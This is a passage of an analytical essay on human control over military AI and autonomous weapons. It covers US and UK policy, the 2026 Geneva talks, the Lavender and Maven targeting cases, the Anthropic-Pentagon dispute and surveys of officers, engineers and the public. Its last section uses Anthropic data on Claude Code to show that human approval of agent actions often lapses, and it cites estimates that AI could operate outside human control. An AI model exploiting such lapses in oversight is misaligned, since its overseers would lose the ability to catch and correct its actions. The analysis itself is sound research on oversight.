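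A weapon that met all these requirements might well be under meaningful human control. But the Pentagon decides for itself what level of human judgment is appropriate, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the rule. Campaigners want a minimum standard that no defense ministry can change.

Officials also describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive contains no such requirement. President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. Both statements may describe what the armed forces do or intend, but a later commander could act otherwise without breaking the directive. The advocacy group ARI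 warns in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from choosing and killing people "without real human control".

The directive's status became uncertain in 2026. In early March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a January Pentagon memo prioritizing rapid AI adoption had "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. That is doubtful, because the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as policy on 26 March. On 5 June, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, so a new version may already have replaced the 2023 text.

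The memorandum, which gives some idea of what the administration wants from an update, calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An operator on the loop could meet that definition, as could a commander who reviewed the results the next day and changed the settings. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Reliability would satisfy many commanders, but the principle that a person should decide needs separate protection. Horowitz suggested that Congress write that principle into law.

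### British policy and the accountable person

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes how the ministry's branches govern AI. The ministry published five ethical principles in 2022 and more detailed directives in 2024. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have since named a senior officer for responsible AI. Each officer submits a yearly statement on whether their organisation follows the policy and supports it with evidence that auditors can check.

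The ministry's approach to human involvement starts from "the human as the accountable actor". What people must do depends on whether they develop, check or use a system, and on their legal duties in that role. This could produce better control than a rule about the moment of firing, because an engineer who finds a fault during testing may save more people than an operator with two seconds to object. The approach would also allow a weapon to fire without approval, provided the people responsible can still meet their legal duties.

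Naming an accountable person satisfies only part of the tracing condition, because that person must also understand the system. The ministry acknowledges that this is difficult. In their statements, its officers identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the biggest challenge. Over half of the organisations, but not all, had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The senior officers do not test or certify systems, or run their use in operations.

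Novel, risky or contentious uses "may" need approval at very senior levels, including from ministers. An autonomous weapon would presumably qualify, but "may" leaves room for discretion. The ministry describes its progress as at a "formative stage", and the Army, in its contribution, warns against governance that is "overly bureaucratic". Because this is a government department's account of its own procedures, it is good evidence of British policy but weak evidence of what a British unit would do under attack.

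### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. A group of government experts has worked on a draft text, which in 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context. That wording combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term. Bonnie Docherty welcomed the draft's structure in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September. The draft would prohibit some systems and regulate others, with an emphasis on the human role in using force.

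On 21 November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not settle whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting them. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, Reuters reported, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

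Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. Two years of drafting could narrow the disagreement over what human control means, and armed forces could use a good definition even without a treaty. But a non-binding text would leave each government to judge its own weapons, much as the US directive does. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but it would bind only those who joined, and the countries most likely to build these weapons could stay out.

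### When a person approves every strike

Most of these rules concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Armies already use AI more widely for the earlier step of suggesting whom or what to attack. A person then approves the strike, so there is a human in the loop. The US directive applies only to weapons, so it generally excludes software that only recommends targets. Yet Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists choosing targets and weighing civilian harm among the life-and-death decisions that militaries are partly handing to AI.

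Lavender, an Israeli system used during the war in Gaza, is the best-known example. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

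The two sides agree that the system exists and that intelligence staff used it. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) lists Lavender among AI systems deployed for precision targeting. This contradicts the Israeli description but does not show how carefully people checked the system's output. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 10 to 20 percent in a table of "documented" incidents, but the rate is still an allegation.

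If the officers' account is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and confirming that a target was a man would not have cleared any of the wrongly marked men. Reviewing each person for 20 seconds would take a little over 200 hours. Reviewing each for an hour would take 37,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 analysts. A force could do the longer review, but it would lose some of the speed for which it adopted the software. If the Israeli account is right, the analysts exercised much more control. An observer who knew only that a person had approved every strike could not tell which account was right.

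The United States faced similar questions in its war against Iran, which began in late February 2026. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps staff use them to identify targets. Language models can assist with this work, and NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, US forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike is established, but its cause and Claude's part in the campaign rest on press reports, which do not show that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target.

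The rate of attacks does not show how long people had to decide on each one, because planners prepare many targets before a war and several teams work at once. At a thousand attacks in a day, or one every 86 seconds, fifty teams working around the clock would have had over an hour for each attack. To judge how well people checked the targets, an investigator would need to know how long reviewers spent on each one, what they looked at and how often they refused approval.

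The evidence reviewers have may matter more than the time they have. Suppose a drone makes ten identification mistakes. A reviewer with separate, recent images who catches four in five will miss two. But if five of the mistakes come from old records, and the reviewer has only the same records, the reviewer cannot catch those five. Even after catching four of the others, the reviewer will miss six. If outdated data caused the school strike, an unhurried officer reading the same file might have approved it too. Automation bias would let more mistakes through, but even a properly sceptical reviewer can miss mistakes when relying on the same data as the drone.

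Speed was the main concern at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, but no serving commander or Pentagon official. The hearing is therefore better evidence of what critics fear than of how targeting staff work.

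Several proposals would close the gap in the directive. The House Armed Services Committee wants it to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system. The Senate's bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what that judgment involves. A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but it would not help a reviewer who had no new information. A requirement to check each target against a second, recent source would address the kind of error reported at the school, but the military would miss targets that moved before the second source arrived.

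### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. OpenAI, a competitor, accepted the "any lawful use" condition.

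Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on weapons than this suggests. Anthropic's chief executive objected to full autonomy because current models were too unreliable, and did not argue that a machine must never make a lethal choice. The Pentagon says that it keeps people in charge. They disagreed about whether a company may impose its own limit on a use that government policy would allow. The directive, for example, allows some weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

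The Pentagon bases its case on the chain of command: voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. A commander who plans an operation around a model also needs to know that its maker will not withdraw it halfway through. The June memorandum therefore told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system US forces depend on. If reports of Claude's role in Iran are accurate, the military was relying on the model within days of the order to stop using it, which makes the worry about dependence understandable.

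This argument is strongest against a supplier that can switch off a system in use, and weaker against one that declines, before signing, to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, since the Pentagon can then buy elsewhere. Anthropic could add that "lawful" is a weak limit while the law does not clearly require human control. The company knows its model's faults better than most customers do, and the tracing condition requires someone with that knowledge to take part in the decision. If companies cannot restrict how the armed forces use their models, the Pentagon will have to acquire the knowledge through its own testing. The memorandum ordered agencies to prepare standard methods for this testing.

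The courts have not settled the dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. These cases concern the government's powers over a supplier, so even a final ruling would not determine how much human control a weapon needs.

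### What officers mean by oversight

The American officers Lushenko surveyed trusted fully autonomous systems less than systems that shared control with a person. Many Finnish staff officers wrote that a machine must not decide to use lethal force. Whether these two groups want what ethicists want depends on what they would count as control. Two cases show how standards of control can differ. In one, an analyst has 20 seconds to approve a target and sees only the machine's own data. In the other, a ship's automatic missile defence fires without approval, but its crew understand it well and it operates over empty sea.

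| Standard | The analyst's approval | The missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| A human in the loop | Passes | Fails |
| Appropriate human judgment (US) | Could pass if the Pentagon applied the standard to such software and judged this enough | Can pass |
| Context-appropriate involvement (UK) | Depends on whether the analyst can meet the legal duties of the role | Can pass |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably fails | Can pass |
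| Asaro's considered decision | Fails | Fails if firing could kill someone |

Lushenko's scenarios described control as shared but didn't specify how long the person had to decide, what else the person could see or whether refusing carried a penalty. An officer who preferred shared control might have imagined a careful review or a quick signature. The survey therefore supports only the weak conclusion that officers, on average, prefer a person to have some part in the decision.

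Some officers' comments are closer to the ethicists' demands. The Finns who would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield wanted to understand how the system worked, which is close to the tracing condition. Those who refused to let a machine decide about lethal force sound more like Asaro. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the important question is whether AI supports or controls the process of attacking targets, and he called appropriate human judgment "the standard that matters". His standard would keep people in charge but does not require them to approve each engagement.

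Officers and ethicists also want oversight for different purposes. Commanders value a reviewer for catching errors and for showing afterwards that somebody checked. If the reviewer caught no errors for a year, a commander might reasonably move them to other work. Asaro would keep the reviewer because he thinks a person's considered decision is what makes the killing legitimate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept removing the reviewer, provided the weapon still responded to the right reasons and someone who understood it was accountable for it.

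A survey could measure how much control officers want by asking what they would give up for it. Researchers could have officers choose between a system that loses one target in ten because a reviewer must consult a second source, and one that loses none because the reviewer approves from the machine's file. Officers who chose the first would be accepting the loss of some targets in exchange for a real check. If most chose the second, their preference for oversight would be compatible with the kind of approval that the Israeli officers described.

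## Surveys that put the groups side by side

Researchers have usually surveyed officers and the public separately, with differently worded questions, so a gap between their answers may come from the wording. Asking everyone the same questions makes it easier to test for a divide, but few researchers have done so, and one of the broadest comparisons is almost twenty years old.

### Four groups in 2007

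*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) analysed online survey answers from 430 people. Of these, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, and many belonged to more than one group. The other 116 had none of this experience and represented the general public. Arkin is the roboticist who defends autonomous weapons, and the US Army paid for the research.

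For each of six roles, from reconnaissance to crowd control, respondents judged whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, or an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including lethal ones. On average across the roles, 62 percent of those with policymaking experience found the autonomous robot acceptable, compared with 55 percent of those with military experience, 53 percent of roboticists and 43 percent of the public.

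The public was also less willing to accept human soldiers, so this may not simply be a divide between people who plan wars and people who don't, though it looks like one. The clearest evidence comes from a second set of questions, which mentioned taking human life in open warfare and covert operations.

| Experience | Accept a human soldier | Accept a robot under a soldier's control | Accept an autonomous robot | Fall from soldier to autonomous robot |
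|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaking | 81% | 71% | 45% | 36 points |
| Military | 79% | 70% | 44% | 35 points |
| Robotics research | 65% | 54% | 31% | 34 points |
| None of these | 64% | 49% | 25% | 39 points |

Acceptance of autonomous robots was 20 points higher among people with policymaking experience than among the public, but their acceptance of soldiers was also 17 points higher. Replacing the soldier with an autonomous robot lowered acceptance by 34 to 39 points in every group. Much of the apparent disagreement about machines is therefore about military force. Some of it does concern machines, because the public started from a lower level and its support fell by about three-fifths, compared with a little under half among policymakers.

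Although policymakers were more accepting of robots, they were also more likely to worry about civilians. Seventy-four percent of them called the risk to civilian lives a significant concern, compared with 67 percent of the public and 58 percent of those with military experience. The war-college officers similarly supported systems they distrusted.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Most respondents volunteered after seeing a notice in a robotics newsletter, a magazine article or an online group, or after hearing Arkin speak. Moshkina and Arkin also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, but only 13 replied. With 69 policymakers, chance alone could move a percentage by up to about 12 points either way. The researchers accept that the sample does not represent the wider population, and they treat the comparisons between groups as descriptive.

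The groups also overlap heavily. Twenty-seven percent of the roboticists had military experience, which is about 63 people, or half of the military group. By the same calculation, more than half of the policymakers were also roboticists. Because many people's answers count in more than one group, the real gaps between the professions may be wider than the published ones.

Another 87 people began the survey but answered too few questions for the researchers to use their responses. They stopped most often at the first questions about where soldiers and robots would be acceptable. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, the results exclude some of the firmest objectors and overstate acceptance in every group.

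Roboticists' views differed by where they were raised. On the questions about taking life, those raised in the United States averaged 2.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the use is acceptable) to 5 (strongly disagree), while those raised elsewhere averaged 3.3. The gap appeared in questions about soldiers as well as robots.

### Blame and disobedience

The same respondents rated how responsible various people would be if an autonomous robot made a lethal mistake. Senior military authorities were held significantly responsible by 77 percent of respondents, the robot's designer by 71 percent, politicians by 58 percent and the robot itself by 41 percent. When a soldier controlled the robot, 89 percent blamed the soldier and about 40 percent blamed the designer. Respondents placed more of the responsibility on the people who had built or sent the robot when no soldier controlled it.

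At least 77 percent therefore thought that somebody would be responsible for errors. This seems to count against Sparrow's claim that autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap, but it doesn't cover his hardest case, in which the machine works as its designers intended and chooses to kill prisoners. Someone could blame a designer for a faulty robot and still not know whom to blame for those killings.

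Two of the groups held their own side responsible less often than the public did. Among people with military experience, 71 percent held senior military authorities responsible, compared with 79 percent of the public. Among policymakers, 46 percent held politicians responsible, compared with 61 percent of the public. The first gap could easily be due to chance, and the second is borderline. Roboticists held robot designers responsible about as often as everyone else did.

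Sixty percent of respondents with military experience thought it acceptable for a robot to refuse an unethical order, compared with 66 percent of the public, 56 percent of roboticists and 49 percent of policymakers. Moshkina and Arkin conclude that respondents cared more about a robot's ethics than about keeping it under human control. That goes a little too far, because a robot that can only refuse orders can block an attack but not start one. A person could accept such a robot and still demand that a human approve every attack.

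Most people in every group also wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, from 58 percent of those with military experience to 70 percent of the public. Only about 2 percent overall would accept lower standards.

### Defence staff, engineers and officials

In a later Dutch project, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum asked more directly about the moral concerns that ethicists raise. Santoni de Sio is one of the philosophers who proposed the tracking and tracing conditions for human control. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) reports one study with staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence and another with civilians. Participants read a scenario in which a vehicle approaches a military supply convoy at high speed in a conflict area. Both groups were more anxious about an autonomous weapon than about a drone with a human operator, and thought the autonomous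 weapon showed less respect for the dignity of human life.

Dignity is central to the arguments of Asaro and Sparrow, so it matters that people inside a defence ministry share the concern. It is less clear how strongly they share it. Verdiesen and colleagues reported the two studies separately because the samples differed and neither was representative. Both groups could have moved in the same direction even if either was far more worried than the other. Respondents who felt anxious about a weapon could also still have wanted to have it.

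Between December 2020 and April 2021, the research organisation RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers who worked for defence contractors or large Silicon Valley companies, or had graduated from leading computer science departments. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, and this discomfort was uniform. Most were comfortable with a wide range of other military uses, although people expect engineers to be at odds with the armed forces, especially since staff at some technology companies have protested against military contracts.

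ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* reports that almost 20 percent of the engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with under 2 percent of those in Silicon Valley. Yet nearly 90 percent of all participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression, so an engineer who dislikes autonomous weapons is not necessarily a pacifist.

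Only 1.1 percent of the people RAND approached took part, which implies that it approached more than 100,000. The Pentagon's AI centre and its Office of Net Assessment paid for the study, according to the Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. Engineers hostile to the Pentagon may have ignored the invitation, or may have been especially keen to respond. With such a low response rate, either tendency could have changed the results considerably.

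CSET's own 2019 survey of AI professionals had a similar problem, with 164 replies and a response rate of 1.4 percent. Thirty-eight percent felt positive about working on Pentagon projects, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent felt negative. Fifty-nine percent found the possibility of causing harm the most convincing reason to refuse. CSET treats willingness to work on a project as a measure of behaviour and RAND's comfort ratings as a measure of attitude. But both surveys measured what people said, because saying you would work on a project is not the same as working on it.

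These results are dated. The engineers answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, before ChatGPT and before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, any of which could have changed their minds in either direction. Later surveys of AI researchers have been larger but have covered broader topics. A report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites a survey of 2,778 published researchers about the future of AI and a 2026 survey led by MIT, in which 272 experts ranked AI risks and named national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to them. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI could develop faster than people can understand or control it. The letter shows that many insiders are worried, but not what share of them are, because only those who agreed signed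 it.

The same think tank has produced the most recent survey of officials. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, questioned 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The project set out to reach policymakers, military planners and technical experts, so it was well suited to comparing them, but the researchers published only combined results. They write that views on the opportunities AI offers split along professional lines, but give no figures for the split.

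The practitioners' views were closer to those of military AI's critics than their jobs might suggest. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. Sixty-two percent ranked AI making decisions move too fast for human command among their top three military worries. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

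The sample probably explains part of this. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and participants' recommendations, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured people already interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Inviting more people from the same networks would not correct any bias in them, although two of the project's supporters say in a foreword that the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far either way. The survey is good evidence that experienced officials can hold these worries, but it doesn't reliably show how common the worries are.

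### What the machine would do

In the 2007 survey, the robot's job mattered much more than the respondent's. Taking all 430 people together, acceptance of an autonomous robot varied by role:

| Role | Accept an autonomous robot |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 85% |
| Sentry | 73% |
| Hostage rescue | 41% |
| Direct combat | 40% |
| Prison guard | 40% |
| Crowd control | 30% |

Acceptance varied by 55 points across the robot's roles and by 19 points across the groups surveyed. The public, the most reluctant group, accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance more often (77 percent) than policymakers, the least reluctant, accepted one for crowd control (43 percent). Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people object most where a robot might use force among civilians. Direct combat fits this explanation less well, since it was almost as unpopular as guarding prisoners.

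The practitioners in 2026 drew similar distinctions. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, 96 percent chose a rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. Seventy percent would stop AI from starting military action that could lead to escalation between states, and 56 percent would ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation. The other 44 percent do not necessarily approve of autonomous weapons. Some may have been thinking of missile defence, and others may consider such weapons wrong but unlikely to cause large-scale harm.

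These practitioners also cared how widely an AI system could act, and many accepted autonomy within a limited job. When asked which kind of AI system developers should prioritise, 28 percent chose highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, but only 10 percent chose highly autonomous systems that could do many things. Another 28 percent preferred general-purpose systems with little autonomy.

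The public makes comparable distinctions in countries with very different armed forces and enemies. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people conducted early in 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries, including Finland and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Americans gave average ratings of 5.22 to analysing satellite images for enemy supply routes, 4.85 to identifying targets for air strikes and 4.31 to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

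That last system had the least support in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support, and the rest was among people within the same country. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society in general, followed by hawkish views on the use of force.

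### How the wording changes the answer

The people who gave the autonomous defence system a lukewarm rating had firmer views on the principle that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Agreement averaged 6.05 out of 7 among American respondents and 6.13 among British ones. A campaigner could accurately quote these figures as proof that the public rejects autonomous weapons, and an arms manufacturer could just as accurately quote the 4.31 from the same survey as proof that Americans cautiously accept them.

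Some respondents may have seen no conflict between the two answers. The description of the defence system did not mention killing, so they may have pictured it destroying drones or empty vehicles. They may also have thought that the commander who switched it on was in control. Others probably hadn't considered what the principle would rule out, since people tend to agree with statements of principle, especially reasonable-sounding ones. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because one scale measured agreement and the other appropriateness.

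People also found the principle easier to judge. Of the 1,000 Americans, 928 gave an opinion on the statement about life and death, but only 779 rated the defence system. Those who objected to lethal autonomy in principle rated the system lower, so the principle had some influence where it applied, but it had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together.

In the 2007 survey, acceptance of autonomous robots fell from 51 percent when the questions listed roles to 33 percent when they mentioned taking human life. Moshkina and Arkin think the wording may be responsible. If so, it had a similar effect on acceptance of human soldiers, which fell from 85 to 68 percent. The settings also changed, from jobs such as standing guard to wars and covert operations, so the full 18-point drop for robots cannot be attributed to the mention of killing. To isolate the effect of the wording,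 researchers would have to describe the same mission to everyone and tell only half of them that people would die.

*How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) argues that questions about specific applications can bias surveys meant to inform the debate on whether autonomous weapons are permissible. It also warns about questions that stir up moral emotions or describe robots in human terms. The first warning is reasonable if a survey covers only one application, because someone asked about a machine that shoots down missiles has not given an opinion on one that hunts people. But the nine-country results show that general questions can also mislead, since many people endorse a rule and then tolerate what looks like an exception. A survey with only one kind of question will therefore give a partial picture.

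### How large the gaps are

| Who answered | What they judged | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers, soldiers, roboticists and the public (Moshkina and Arkin) | Whether an autonomous robot is acceptable, averaged over six roles | 19 points (62% of policymakers, 43% of the public) |
| The same people | Whether it is acceptable when the question mentions taking life | 20 points (45% of policymakers, 25% of the public) |
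| The same people | Whether a robot may refuse an unethical order | 17 points (66% of the public, 49% of policymakers) |
| Dutch defence staff and civilians (Verdiesen and colleagues) | Anxiety about an autonomous weapon and a human-operated drone | Both more anxious about the autonomous weapon; sizes not comparable |
| Engineers at contractors and software companies, and graduates (RAND) | Comfort with unsupervised lethal force | Discomfort in all groups, 71% overall |
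| US national security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Red lines for military AI | No results by profession |
| The public in nine countries (Jungherr and colleagues) | Six military uses of AI | About 5% of the variation in support lies between countries |

Answers in these surveys depended most on the use described. In 2007, acceptance of autonomous robots varied by up to 55 points between uses and by about 20 points between groups, and most of the gap between groups also appeared when the question was about human soldiers. The effect of wording is harder to separate from that of the situation described, but wording could plausibly account for as large a difference as group membership.

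These figures depend partly on what the researchers chose to include. In a survey limited to combat and crowd control, how a system is used would matter much less, and a comparison of generals with peace campaigners would show a wider gap between groups. Respondents to the 2007 survey also classified themselves, so a person who had served briefly thirty years earlier counted as military alongside a serving colonel. Trust also varies within the military, since cadets trusted AI more than war-college officers did when both took the same survey.

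All of these surveys measured opinions about machines, but groups may differ more in how they use machines. West Point cadets, for example, resisted wrong advice better than the public did, despite reporting similar trust in AI. A commander choosing a crew would learn more from how well its members resist wrong advice than from whether they approve of autonomous robots.

### Ethicists

None of these surveys treats ethicists as a separate group. The closest substitute is a set of three statements that Jungherr and colleagues drew from the literature on autonomous weapons and put to the public. Besides the one about life and death, the statements were that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Americans' agreement with each of these two averaged about 5.2 out of 7. Much of the public therefore agrees with the conclusions that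 many critics reach, at least when presented with them.

It would be useful to know whether ethicists as a group, like the public, object less to a machine defending a convoy than they do in principle, or whether their answers are more consistent. Asaro's principle and Santoni de Sio's conditions already imply different answers about an automatic defence system.

Researchers could compare ethicists with serving officers by asking both groups the questions the public has already answered, including the ones about human soldiers. They would need to recruit the ethicists from professional societies so that the sample included people who have never published on weapons. If the ethicists also rated human soldiers lower than the officers did, some of their apparent distrust of machines would be an objection to war.

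## How users, managers and critics judge AI agents

The makers of AI agents can see how millions of people use them, whereas outsiders rarely see how soldiers use their weapons day to day. A coding agent is a program that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to finish a task. Its maker can record each time a user approves an action, refuses one or presses stop. Unlike surveys of officers, these records show what people actually let a machine do. But they come from companies that sell the agents, and they mostly concern programmers.

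### What users let a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops, for whatever reason.)

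Anthropic attributes the rise in both automatic approval and interruption to a change in how people supervise agents, though the first looks like growing trust and the second like growing distrust. Beginners who approve each action seldom need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad action when the agent asks. Users who have turned off these requests can stop a bad action only by interrupting. In the terms used for weapons, they have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

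This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Suppose the rate of interruption depended only on whether automatic approval was on, and all sessions had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 percent as automatic sessions went from 20 to 40 percent, users would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns in automatic sessions and only 1 percent in the others, which is a very large difference. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It could test its explanation by publishing separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session.

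The experienced users are also an unusual group. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before then. The surveys of F-16 pilots' growing trust in Auto-GCAS may have the same problem.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

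Anthropic concludes that people give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle. Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. But a user who won't hand over a task that the agent will fail half the time may be trusting it the right amount. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session on average to 3.3 times. People whose trust follows a system's reliability should behave like this, although these people work for the company that built it.

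### Whether users still check

Permission requests are a weaker safeguard than they look. Users approve 97 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would do the same if 97 percent of the actions were harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

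This comes close to the test the experiment with West Point cadets could not provide, because the cadets' adviser was wrong half the time. Here the agent was nearly always right, and people had mostly stopped looking by the time it was wrong. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check, a second program that screens each action and that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Low stakes could explain why testers missed so many commands overall, but they do not easily explain why they got worse as the session went on.

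Users refuse much more often when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. A plan may be easier to judge than a line of code, or users may want the work done differently.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about these habits in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Fifty-seven percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's account. They intervened mainly over the direction of the work. Sixty-five percent had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task and 51 percent because it changed more than they had asked, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

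The same developers gave much less attention to the agent's individual actions. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. These types included reading files that contain passwords and connecting to outside services. The figure was 61 percent among developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully and 67 percent among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code can't reveal everything an agent did, because an agent that writes flawless code may also have sent a password to a stranger.

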